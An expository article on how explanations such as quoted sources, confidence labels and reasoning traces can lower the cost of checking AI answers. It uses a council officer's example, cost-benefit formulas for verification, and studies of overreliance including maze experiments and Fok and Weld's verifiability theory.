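# How explanations can lower the cost of checking AI answers

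## What checking an AI answer involves

Verifying an AI answer means finding out whether it is correct. The time, effort and, often, expertise this takes are the answer's verification cost. People who use assistants built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate more text) cannot check every answer. Designers therefore attach explanations, such as a quoted source, a statement of confidence or an account of the reasoning. Some explanations help people catch a wrong answer, while others only make it more persuasive. Researchers in explainable AI, the field concerned with making AI systems intelligible to people, have run dozens of experiments to find out which explanations have each effect.

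Suppose an officer at a city council is writing a briefing about the local water company, which has published a 40-page report on the state of its network. The officer gives the report to an AI assistant and asks how much the company cut leakage between 2022 and 2025. The assistant answers 12 per cent. The officer must now decide whether to put that figure in the briefing.

### Solving again, checking, accepting

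She could solve the problem again by reading the 40 pages, working out the figure herself and comparing it with the answer, which takes as much work as having no assistant. She could do a full check, which starts from the 12 per cent and confirms everything that must be true for it to be right: that the report gives leakage for both years, that the figures mean what she thinks they mean, that the arithmetic is correct, and that no later page corrects the figures. She could also check only part of this, for example by looking up the 2025 figure, or accept the answer unchecked.

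Fully checking an answer usually takes less work than solving the problem again, because the answer tells the reader what to look for. The amount of work saved varies a good deal, and a reader checking an answer drawn from a report may still have to go through most of it to rule out a correction on a later page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied models rather than people checking candidate solutions, contains a clear example of checking being easier than solving. On a task about reading frames, the ways of dividing a genetic sequence into three-letter units, the models almost never produced a valid answer themselves, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

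The same study shows how a partial check can miss errors. Some candidates in the genetic tasks passed several quick checks and failed only under a longer scan. Similarly, once the officer has found the 2025 figure on the page, she knows that the assistant did not invent it, but she does not know whether it made the right comparison. Asking herself whether 12 per cent sounds reasonable takes even less effort and tells her less. A partial explanation also settles only some of what a full check would, so its value depends on what it leaves unsettled.

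### Wrong answers accepted, right answers rejected

Overreliance is when the officer uses the figure and it is wrong, and underreliance is when she rejects it and it is right. Both terms depend on whether the answer turned out to be correct, which is only one way to score reliance.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is demanding, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of 100 questions of this sort, the officer would get 80 right working alone and the assistant gets 85 right. If she accepts every answer, the pair scores 85 and she has contributed nothing. If she catches 10 of the 15 wrong answers and corrects 8 of them by reading the reports herself, the pair scores 93. If she also rejects 10 right answers and gets only 8 of them right herself, the score falls to 91, and she has read ten reports unnecessarily. In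 this example, underreliance mostly adds to her work, while overreliance puts errors into the briefing.

Besides accuracy, the pair's performance can be measured by how much work its decisions take, which Fok and Weld (2023) allow for in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper that tries to reconcile the conflicting experiments on AI advice. In the better of these cases, the officer reads 10 reports in full instead of 100, plus the work of her checks. It also matters how the pair compares with the AI alone. Fok and Weld describe a group of studies in which explanations helped people do better than they did unaided, but never better than the AI, which was much more accurate than they were. People in such a study may simply have deferred to the AI more often, which would produce the same scores.

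### Explanations made for other purposes

Engineers, auditors and regulators also want explanations, for reasons that have little to do with the officer's decision. An engineer maintaining the assistant may want to know why it misreads tables, and an auditor may want to establish that a lender's model complies with the law. Fok and Weld list debugging, regulatory audit and the discovery of new knowledge among these uses. They also mention the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns people significantly affected by automated decisions.

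These uses call for different qualities. The engineer needs faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the answer, because she cannot fix a fault by tracing it through a false account of that process. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) treats it as vital, in correcting faults and in matters of compliance and accountability, to know whether an explanation derives from the system's own decision process or is a rationalisation after the fact. Faithfulness matters less to the officer. An explanation that misdescribes how the assistant arrived at 12 per cent is still useful to her if it sends her to the page that settles the matter. An explanation can also be faithful but little help in checking an answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model whose numerical weights, printed in full, show faithfully how it decides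 but offer no practical way to verify any one decision. They claim that explanations help with single decisions only to the extent that they make verification possible.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) criticises the common practice of validating new explanation methods against abstract properties, such as faithfulness, without asking what the explanations are for. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) evaluates justifications for a specific purpose. It measures whether seeing a justification helps readers judge if the model's answer is correct, and leaves aside whether the justification reflects the model's thinking. This is close to the concern of the officer, who only wants to know whether to use this one figure.

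### Four kinds of evidence

The people who build the assistant could put several quite different things in front of her.

| Kind of evidence | What the officer might see | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Global | "This assistant gets about 15 in 100 questions on company reports wrong, more when the figures come from tables." | Whether this answer is one of the 15 |
| Background | "Water companies state leakage as a three-year average." | Whether the assistant picked out the right figures |
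| Introspective | "Confidence: 90 per cent", or "I compared the figures for the two years." | Whether the confidence is justified and the account true |
| Extrospective | "Page 23: Leakage in 2025 was 220 megalitres a day, 12 per cent below 2022." | Whether another page corrects this one, and what "leakage" covers |

This four-part division is a convenient way to organize the evidence, but it is not an accepted standard. The parts come from separate discussions, in which the same terms do not always mean the same thing.

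*Global evidence* is information about the system as a whole, such as its accuracy and the conditions in which it fails. The term follows a common distinction in explainable AI between global explanations, which describe an entire model, and local ones, which concern a single output. Researchers in that field often have the model's internal workings in mind, but a reader judging one answer will usually learn more from an error rate. People also supply their own global evidence when they have nothing better. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023), participants judged a system's answers to factual questions, sometimes without all the text they needed. One participant accepted an answer unchecked, based on a rough estimate of the error rate. They noticed that some questions were about two games while the article covered only one, but felt certain anyway, explaining,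 "I think most of the time, AI made the right prediction".

*Background evidence* consists of facts about the subject that a person needs in order to judge the answer but that its supporting text leaves out. The idea comes from the same experiment. In its leading example, a user asks which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers Alicia Vikander and shows a paragraph about the film that lists her in the cast. Vikander is Swedish, so the answer is wrong, but the paragraph doesn't give her nationality, so even a careful reader could miss the error. The officer would have the same problem if the water company's report didn't mention that its figures are three-year averages because its writers assumed everyone knew. Page 23 would then support the 12 per cent word for word, but the fall from the single year 2022 to the single year 2025 might be larger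 or smaller.

Sources define background evidence differently, which affects what a designer would look for. *Background Explanations Reduce Users’ Over-reliance on AI* (2023), a workshop version of the study, defines it as information outside the AI's input, which is the text the system was given for that question. Microsoft's *Background explanations*, an entry in a collection of design advice, defines it as information from outside the AI's training data. The workshop definition fits the experiment better, because Goyal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which the model gave the same answer with or without the extra paragraph. They did this to imitate a system that may already have learned in training the fact that the person lacks.

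*Introspective evidence* is what a system shows or reports about how it reached this answer, including its confidence. Some writers reserve the word for explanations that derive from the actual decision process, as *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* does. The wider sense is more practical because a reader cannot tell by looking whether a model's description of its own reasoning has that basis. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the model only generates more text, without looking back at the process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a more hopeful approach. Researchers train models to report faithfully on their own reasoning, on the hypothesis that a model may have access to internal information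 that outside analysis can hardly recover. A statement such as "I compared the figures for the two years" is introspective evidence because it describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not the description is reliable.

*Extrospective evidence* is material outside the system that bears on whether this answer is right, such as a source passage, a test result, or an argument that can stand on its own. Material counts as extrospective evidence only if the reader can reach it. Language models often invent references, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and a made-up quotation with a page number looks just like a real one until somebody opens the page. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which classifies what surrounds a chatbot's answer, makes a useful distinction between links and words such as "research" or "experts" with no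 identifiable source. A link lets the reader inspect the source but doesn't establish that the source supports the claim, while the words give the reader nothing to inspect. Such words fit none of the four kinds, though they may well persuade.

### Another meaning of "extrospective"

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham et al., 2025) uses "extrospective" in a different sense, for explanations that take account of what the user knows and expects. In its example, a household robot has helped bake a birthday cake that must stay cool until the party. The cake is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the patio table, and the owner asks why. "It has to stay cool" is true but does not help, because the owner already knew that and expected the cake to be in the fridge. The owner may not know that the cake does not fit in the fridge, or how cold it is outside.

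Spillner and colleagues use the term "uncommon ground" for the beliefs that a person and a machine do not share, and they reason that the source of the owner's surprise must lie there. They propose that the robot keep a record of its interactions with each user and use it to estimate which of its facts are likely to be new to that person. The proposal assumes a machine that reasons with explicit facts and rules, which a language model does not do, but they think the framework could extend to learned models.

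For Spillner and colleagues, "extrospective" concerns the person who receives the explanation, whereas in the fourfold division it concerns where the evidence lies. If an assistant remembered that the officer was unfamiliar with water statistics and so mentioned the three-year averages, its explanation would be extrospective in their sense but background evidence in the table's terms. They also call every explanation of a model's internal mechanisms introspective, including those that describe the model as a whole. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) uses the two words in a third way, to distinguish whether a model's statements about itself rest on introspection or on evidence that an outside observer could also have.

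### Borderline cases

The assistant's stated confidence is introspective evidence, but a reader can do little with it alone. A label of "90 per cent" is informative if about nine in ten answers with that label have turned out right, and that record is global evidence. Background and extrospective evidence are also similar, since both lie outside the system, but extrospective evidence comes with the answer as supporting text. If the assistant had quoted a definition of leakage from a glossary alongside page 23, the definition would be part of the case for the answer, and the officer would not have to supply it.

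Designers often combine introspective and extrospective explanations on one screen. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants saw a claim, the system's verdict with its degree of certainty, and an explanation, and they could click to open the documents behind the verdict. The explanation showed which parts of the documents had raised or lowered the system's certainty. It was introspective because it reported what had affected that certainty, and extrospective because it pointed to the documents, so participants could use it either way. The experimenters asked them to mark which of the items on the screen they had based their decision on.

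The hardest case is the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Suppose the assistant writes that page 9 gives 250 megalitres (million litres) a day for 2022 and page 23 gives 220 for 2025, and that the difference of 30 is 12 per cent of 250. If the officer treats this trace as a record of how the assistant reached its answer, it is introspective evidence, and its value depends on how faithful it is. The model might have copied the 12 per cent from a summary on page 2 and produced arithmetic to match. The officer can also treat the trace as an argument, which makes it extrospective evidence. Checking it then means opening two pages and redoing the arithmetic, and the result doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld make a similar point, drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach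 an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification misreports how they reached the answer, but another person may still be able to use it to verify the answer.

What a contradiction in the trace means depends on whether the trace is read as an argument or as a record of how the AI reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed people using ChatGPT to answer factual questions and found that they took inconsistent statements in an explanation as a sign of unreliability. That is the right response to an argument, because the statements cannot all be true. But a record may contain a contradiction and still be accurate, because the process it describes was muddled. Even a sound argument does not always finish the officer's check. The step from 250 to 220 is a fall of 12 per cent, but if both numbers are three-year averages, she still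 does not know how much less water leaked in 2025 than in 2022.

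## Estimating when a check is worth its cost

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than the cost of the check. This depends on four quantities. The error rate, *q*, is the share of answers of this kind that are wrong. The loss, *L*, is what the officer loses by using a wrong answer. The checking cost, *c*, is the time one check takes, and the detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong answers that the check catches.

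If the officer accepts every answer unchecked, she loses *L* whenever one is wrong, or *qL* per answer on average. If she checks, she spends *c* on every answer, including the right ones, and still loses *L* on the wrong answers that get past her, which adds *q*(1 − *d*)*L* on average. Checking therefore saves her *qdL* − *c* per answer, and it pays when

*qdL* > *c*.

The left-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents. Dividing both sides by *dL* shows that the check is worth doing when the error rate exceeds *c*/(*dL*).

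An officer who catches a mistake still needs the right figure for her briefing, so *L* is the time she saves by avoiding the mistake minus the time she spends finding that figure. If using a wrong figure would lead to 160 minutes of corrections and apologies, and finding the right one in the report takes 60 minutes, then *L* is 100 minutes.

### Two ways of checking the same answer

Suppose that *L* is 100 minutes and that a full check takes the officer 15 minutes and catches 95 per cent of wrong answers. A check aided by an explanation, such as the quotation from page 23, takes 3 minutes and catches 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real detection rates vary with the kind of evidence. The table shows the average minutes she gains or loses per answer compared with accepting it unchecked. The last column is for an explanation so persuasive that she catches only 20 per cent of wrong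 answers.

| Error rate | Full check | Aided check | Aided check, persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −13.1 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| 10% | −5.5 | +3 | −1 |
| 20% | +4 | +9 | +1 |
| 40% | +23 | +21 | +5 |

Leaving the persuasive explanation aside, she does best to accept the answer unchecked when the error rate is below 5 per cent (3 divided by 60). The full check becomes better than no check at about 16 per cent, but the aided check still saves more time at that rate. The full check takes 12 minutes longer than the aided check and catches another 35 per cent of wrong answers, so it is the better choice only when 35*q* exceeds 12, at an error rate above about 34 per cent.

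At an error rate of 10 per cent, the full check prevents an average loss of 9.5 minutes but takes 15, so it leaves her 5.5 minutes worse off. The aided check prevents an average loss of 6 minutes and takes 3, so it saves her 3 minutes. In every 100 answers, it catches 6 of the 10 wrong ones, which leaves 4 wrong answers among the remaining 94. Using one of those 94 loses her about 4 minutes on average, so a 15-minute full check afterwards isn't worthwhile.

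The persuasive explanation turns the gain of 3 minutes into a loss of 1 minute. The officer still spends 3 minutes on the check, so a designer who only timed her would notice no difference. With this explanation, the aided check is the best choice only at error rates between 15 and 16 per cent. It can also do harm if the officer uses it in place of a full check. At an error rate of 40 per cent, she would then save 5 minutes instead of 23.

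Higher stakes favour more thorough checking. If the figure were going to a public inquiry and *L* were 1,000 minutes, the aided check would be worth doing at any error rate above 0.5 per cent, and the full check would be the better choice above about 3.4 per cent.

### Adding the cost of rejecting right answers

So far the officer has never rejected a right answer. To allow for that, let *f* be the share of right answers that a check leads her to reject, and *R* the cost of each such rejection. The check now pays when

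*qdL* − (1 − *q*)*fR* > *c*.

Suppose the aided check makes her reject 5 per cent of right answers, perhaps because the quoted passage uses a term she does not recognise, and she then spends 60 minutes reading the report and arrives at the same 12 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, this adds an average of 2.7 minutes per answer, which reduces the gain from 3 minutes to 0.3. The error rate above which the aided check is worth doing rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. If the full check rejects no right answers, it becomes better than the aided check at an error rate of about 28 per cent instead of 34. Wrongful rejections matter most when the assistant is usually right, because she then has more right answers to reject.

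### Do people weigh costs in this way?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. They argued that a person can rely on the AI, do the task alone or verify the AI's answer, and weighs the effort of each option against its likely benefits, largely unconsciously. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes verifying much easier than the alternatives. Many researchers had instead attributed overreliance to biases in human thinking, with an explanation making people trust the system more or fixate on its answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues had reported the first of their experiments in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI.

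The researchers tested the idea on mazes. Participants recruited online saw a maze with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion of which was the true one. The suggestion was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people scored alone in pilot studies. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants also saw an explanation, either a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit or the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path is thus a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a hard-to-find answer quick to confirm.

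| What the researchers varied | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, of whom 170 were new | Less overreliance with the highlighted path, in medium and hard mazes |
| How obvious the explanation made a mistake (hard mazes) | 286, of whom 31 were new | Least overreliance when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
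| Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze (hard mazes) | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| How much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | More in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for written directions |

The second and third experiments reused participants from earlier ones, and 731 people took part in all. Vasconcelos and colleagues define overreliance as the percentage of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accept, which is 1 − *d* in the officer's calculation. They present most of these percentages only in charts. Their printed estimates come from a statistical model and show the direction and certainty of each difference, but not its size in percentage points.

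The only acceptance rate for wrong suggestions reported outright is 0 per cent, for the path that turned blue after crossing a wall. This corresponds to a detection rate of 100 per cent, but only 15 people saw that version, with about three wrong suggestions each, and no acceptances in about 45 decisions is compatible with a true acceptance rate of several per cent. A path that stopped at the wall did better than written directions or no explanation, but not clearly better than the ordinary highlighted path.

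At every level of difficulty, written directions did no better than a suggestion with no explanation. They gave the same route as the highlighted path, but participants had to trace it through the maze word by word. If any explanation made people more trusting, the written directions should have increased overreliance, but they did not.

In the last experiment, participants chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount at which a person valued the two options equally. Participants gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions, or roughly two cents a maze. The kinds of explanation that people valued more had also reduced overreliance more in the earlier experiments.

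The researchers did not analyse how often participants rejected correct suggestions, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about *f*. But in an exploratory analysis, the highlighted path raised overall accuracy in hard mazes, which suggests that wrongful rejections did not cancel the benefit.

### What the maze results say about earlier experiments

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations made no difference to overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations in those experiments saved people little or no work. When Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether a text was positive or negative, participants could tell at a glance and didn't need help. When the questions came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the logical explanations may have been so complicated that they were no easier than the questions. Buçinca and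 colleagues had people estimate the calories in a photographed meal, with an explanation that listed the ingredients. To check the answer, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze experiments, Vasconcelos says that developers have few explanation techniques that take substantially less work to check than doing the task itself.

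This account is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to those results after seeing them. Without measuring effort separately, they could attribute any failure to reduce overreliance to an explanation that saved too little effort. They predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and when they found no clear reduction, they proposed that medium mazes were not hard enough. The result for easy mazes could also have a simpler cause. The researchers had kept only easy mazes that all six people in a preliminary test solved unaided, so there may have been little overreliance for the path to reduce.

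Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies with a task much closer to the officer's. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia text, one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. There seemed to be no large effect, and they stopped both studies early. At least 7 of 17 participants in one study, and 17 of 57 in the other, wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the harder text. The researchers concluded that finding an answer in five paragraphs was too easy for a highlight to save much effort. A highlighted passage in a 40-page report could save much more, but the maze experiments do not show that it would reduce overreliance.

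Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their feature-based explanations, which pointed to the parts of the input that had influenced the AI, reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. The two results are compatible if the explanations helped people in different ways. Anyone can see that a line goes through a wall, but to judge whether an AI has given weight to the right features, a person may need to know most of the answer already. With feature-based explanations, a harder task therefore also makes the aided check harder, which raises *c* or lowers *d*. When a task is hard, the designer also has to make sure that the check left after the explanation is easy for someone who could not do the task.

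### Misjudged error rates and different kinds of effort

The officer has to apply the rule *qdL* > *c* using the error rate she believes, which may differ from the true one. If the true rate is 10 per cent and she believes it is 3 per cent, she skips an aided check that would have saved her 3 minutes on average. If she believes it is 40 per cent, she does a full check and loses 5.5 minutes on average. People in the maze experiments could estimate how often the AI was wrong, because in the practice rounds they found out after each maze whether they had chosen the right exit. Someone who uses an assistant at work may never learn which of its answers were mistaken.

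An average error rate can also mislead someone who knows it exactly. A system that is wrong on 10 per cent of all questions may be wrong far more often on those its source covers only in part, such as the questions about two games in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. The *q* in the rule should be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, given what the person can already see. An explanation can change her estimate of *q* before she checks anything, and if it lowers the estimate without good reason, she may skip the check.

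Effort is harder to measure than in the example, which counts only minutes. Vasconcelos and colleagues count mental effort as well as time, and some of their participants enjoyed the mazes, which would have made checking feel like less effort than spending the same time on a dull report. The same three minutes are also a greater burden for someone with no time to spare. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

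People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists measure with a questionnaire on "need for cognition". In the hard mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that this trait changed the effect of explanations. In the medium ones, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations helped people with a high need for cognition less. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that such people benefited more. In one of its two experiments, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar with the help of suggested solutions. Across both experiments, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it further. A designer who estimates *c* and *d* for an average user may therefore be wrong about many users, in a direction that is hard to predict.

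The loss may also fall on somebody else. If the officer's colleagues would have to deal with a wrong figure, she spends time on the check and they get most of the benefit. A check that is worthwhile for the council can then be a poor use of her own time.

### A simulation of the influence of other users

People are also influenced by how they see others use the same system, and experiments on one person at a time leave out this influence. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) studied it in a simulation of 400 users. The simulation contains no data on people. Its results show what happens when the simulated users follow rules that Biswas wrote.

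At each of 100 steps, a simulated user faces a task and either solves it alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked or verifies it. To choose between accepting and verifying, the user weighs the cost of checking against its expected benefit, much as the officer does. The benefit is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance of detecting the error and by the user's chance of solving the task unaided, plus a smaller amount for improving partly right answers. Users revise their estimates as they go. Those who verify learn how good the answer was, while the others get a weaker and overly optimistic signal.

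Biswas then added social influence, so that the more of a user's neighbours had just accepted an answer unchecked, the more attractive it became for the user to do the same. As the strength of this influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which users verified the answer fell from 29 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

Biswas compared several remedies in one unfavourable setting, with a poor AI, hard tasks and a social influence of 0.3. Users there verified 4 per cent of the time. Cutting the cost of checking to a quarter raised this only to 12 per cent. Regret, which is how much less users gain than they would by always choosing the best action, did not fall, going from 0.22 to 0.24. Biswas attributes this to the social influence, which remains when the cost of checking falls.

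The simulation's settings make the result less surprising. On a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, the cut reduced the cost of checking an average hard task from 0.15 to about 0.04. A user whose neighbours all accepted answers unchecked had an extra 0.3 in favour of doing the same, nearly three times what the cut saved. The definition of regret may also have contributed. When the cost of checking falls, the best available choice often improves, so users who still do not check fall further short of it, even if they do no worse than before.

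Making other users' checks visible worked much better, with everyone verifying and regret falling to 0.07. But Biswas set the strength of this remedy at 1.0, more than three times that of the influence it had to counteract, and weaker versions produced only a partial recovery. When Biswas varied the simulation's parameters in a separate analysis, the cost of verification had the largest effect on both overreliance and regret in the same unfavourable setting. Biswas proposes testing the prediction on people over many sessions by varying whether they can see others checking the AI's answers and recording how often they check for themselves.

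## Deciding which part of the check an explanation should take over

The rule for when to check treats the cost and detection rate of an aided check as fixed, but a designer can change both by choosing which parts of the check to make easy. Fok and Weld offer a theory to guide that choice, based on their claim that explanations help with single decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer.

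Their main example is the question of whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If an AI only answers yes, a person can't confirm this without solving the maze herself. The pair does only as well as the AI if she accepts the answer, and only as well as she would alone if she ignores it, so neither policy produces complementary performance. If the AI also draws the path, she can follow it, accept the answer if the path works, and solve only the mazes where it doesn't.

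Fok and Weld give an extreme, invented example. An AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets only 10 per cent right, but its explanations let people identify exactly which answers are right. Working alone, Avery gets 80 per cent right and Blake 50 per cent. Each accepts the AI's right answers and sorts the remaining 90 per cent unaided. Avery then scores 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 per cent and Blake 55 per cent, so both gain from an AI far less accurate than they are. This calculation assumes that they do as well on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest. If Avery would have sorted all of the AI's 10 per cent correctly anyway, Avery's score would stay at 80 per cent.

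Real explanations rarely separate right answers from wrong ones so well, but similar arithmetic shows the least they must achieve. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy alone. As before, *d* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right answers that she rejects, and she then solves the rejected questions herself, with her usual accuracy. Compared with accepting everything, the pair gains (1 − *a*)*dh* from the wrong answers that she catches and corrects. It loses *af*(1 − *h*) from the right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. The pair therefore beats the AI when

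*d*/*f* > *a*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *a*)*h*).

The officer gets 80 in 100 questions right and the assistant 85, which makes the right-hand side about 1.4. To improve on the assistant, she has to be more than 1.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the assistant were right 99 per cent of the time, she would have to be about 25 times as likely. A vague feeling that something looks odd may be enough to improve on a mediocre system, but improving on a very accurate one takes evidence that hardly ever casts doubt on a right answer.

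### Certificates

A drawn path is evidence of this kind, and Fok and Weld compare it to a certificate in computer science. A certificate is a short piece of evidence that quickly confirms a yes answer to a problem that may take very long to solve. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems that have such a certificate whenever the answer is yes, and its hardest problems are called NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

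A graph is a set of points joined by lines. One NP-complete problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. With 50 points, there are about 7 × 10²³ ways to assign the colours, but anyone given a finished colouring can check it by looking at each line once.

The comparison with mazes is only an analogy, because a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. For a person, however, solving a maze takes much more work than checking a solution. A hard maze in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had 2,500 squares. Someone solving it might have to explore many of them, while someone checking a drawn path only has to follow the squares on it.

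A certificate may confirm one answer but be useless for confirming the opposite one. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze can be solved. But if the path runs through a wall, the person checking it learns only that this explanation failed, and she still has to solve the maze to find out whether another path exists. Participants in the maze experiments didn't have this problem, because a path through a wall always meant that the suggested exit was wrong.

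A "no" answer needs different evidence from a "yes". For a maze, that evidence could be an unbroken wall separating the entrance from the exit, which a person can trace much as she would trace a path. For the three-colour problem, nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would confirm every "no". Similarly, a single quotation can confirm that the officer's report gives a leakage figure for 2025, but not that the report never corrects that figure.

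### Explanations that settle part of the question

Fok and Weld suggest that an explanation can help without settling everything. They place verifiability on a spectrum, from problems whose outcome is unrelated to the available information to hard puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. As a middle case, they imagine an AI that highlights 90 per cent of the path through a maze. They argue that this may reduce the effort of verification enough to produce complementary performance.

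The benefit would depend on which 10 per cent of the path is missing. If the AI's mistakes are equally likely to fall anywhere along the path, a person who follows the visible part will find nine in ten of them. But the AI might leave out exactly the stretch it could not solve. The visible part would then be correct in every maze, even when the answer is wrong, so the person would find no errors without searching the gap herself. If there is no way across the gap, she would have to rule out every possible route to be sure.

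In another variant, the maze has three exits, and the task is to find the one with the shortest path from the start. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. Fok and Weld conjecture that this would not produce complementary performance, because the person learns nothing about the other two exits and still has almost as much work to do. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would produce it, because the person could then compare the lengths.

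Even three paths, one to each exit, may not show which exit is closest. In a maze without loops, only one direct path leads to each exit, so comparing the paths settles the question. In a maze with loops, the AI might draw a needlessly long path to one exit and make it look further away than it is. The person can see that each path is sound, but not that it is the shortest. The officer would face the same problem if she asked which of three water companies had cut leakage most. A quotation about the winner alone would tell her little, and quotations about all three would let her compare them only if the assistant had found the right figure for each.

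### Explanations left incomplete to make people think

Fok and Weld did not test any of these claims about maze variants. The closest later work may be the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, by de Jong, Paananen, Tag and van Berkel. In one, 264 participants looked for shortest paths. In the other, mentioned earlier, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar. Both compared no explanation, a full explanation and a deliberately incomplete one.

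The visible part of the 90 per cent path is meant to save people work. De Jong and colleagues left out part of their explanations to make people reason for themselves before accepting an answer. Researchers call this technique cognitive forcing. Another example is making people wait before they can see the AI's explanation.

Overreliance with incomplete explanations was between the levels with full explanations and with none. If prompting people to think were all that mattered, incomplete explanations should have reduced overreliance most. Fok and Weld's theory would predict the observed order, because an incomplete explanation confirms part of the answer. This gives their 90 per cent conjecture some indirect support, although the evidence concerns overreliance, not complementary performance.

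An explanation that settles part of the check reduces the person's effort, whereas cognitive forcing adds to it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simpler ways of showing explanations in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced overreliance, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often. In the officer's calculation, forcing raises *d* but also raises *c* and *f*.

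*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) discusses what this effort could mean at work but does not measure it. Professionals with productivity targets can't easily use a tool that deliberately slows them down, and their employers may switch to a competing tool without the added friction. De Jong also reports that participants in the earlier experiments engaged with forcing when they felt capable of reasoning independently, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore help least with the questions people find hardest, which are also the ones where a certificate could save the most work.

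### The evidence from earlier studies

To support their theory, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the human-AI pair achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation allowed verification | Complementary performance | Results | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Mostly predictions (reoffending, income, prices) and classification (fake reviews, toxic comments, images) |
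| No | Yes, but also with only the AI's answer and confidence | 3 | Judging sentiment, logical reasoning, classifying images |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, two sets of multiple-choice questions |

Every result fits the pattern, and chance alone is unlikely to produce so close a match. But Fok and Weld judged whether each explanation allowed verification after the results were published, and some of these judgements could have gone the other way. For example, two of the results concern multiple-choice questions about long texts, with a written rationale for the AI's answer. Fok and Weld put one among the 21 failures and the other, where the rationale was interactive, among the five successes.

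The entry for mazes is also a problem because it lists the highlighted paths, which reduced overreliance, but omits the written directions from the same series of experiments, which gave the same route and made no difference. If written directions allow verification, they are a counterexample to the theory. If they don't, because following them takes too long, then "allows verification" means little more than "saves enough work to help", and no experiment could refute the theory. Fok and Weld acknowledge that their claim may seem self-evident, but reply that most research has pursued other goals, such as describing the AI's reasoning faithfully.

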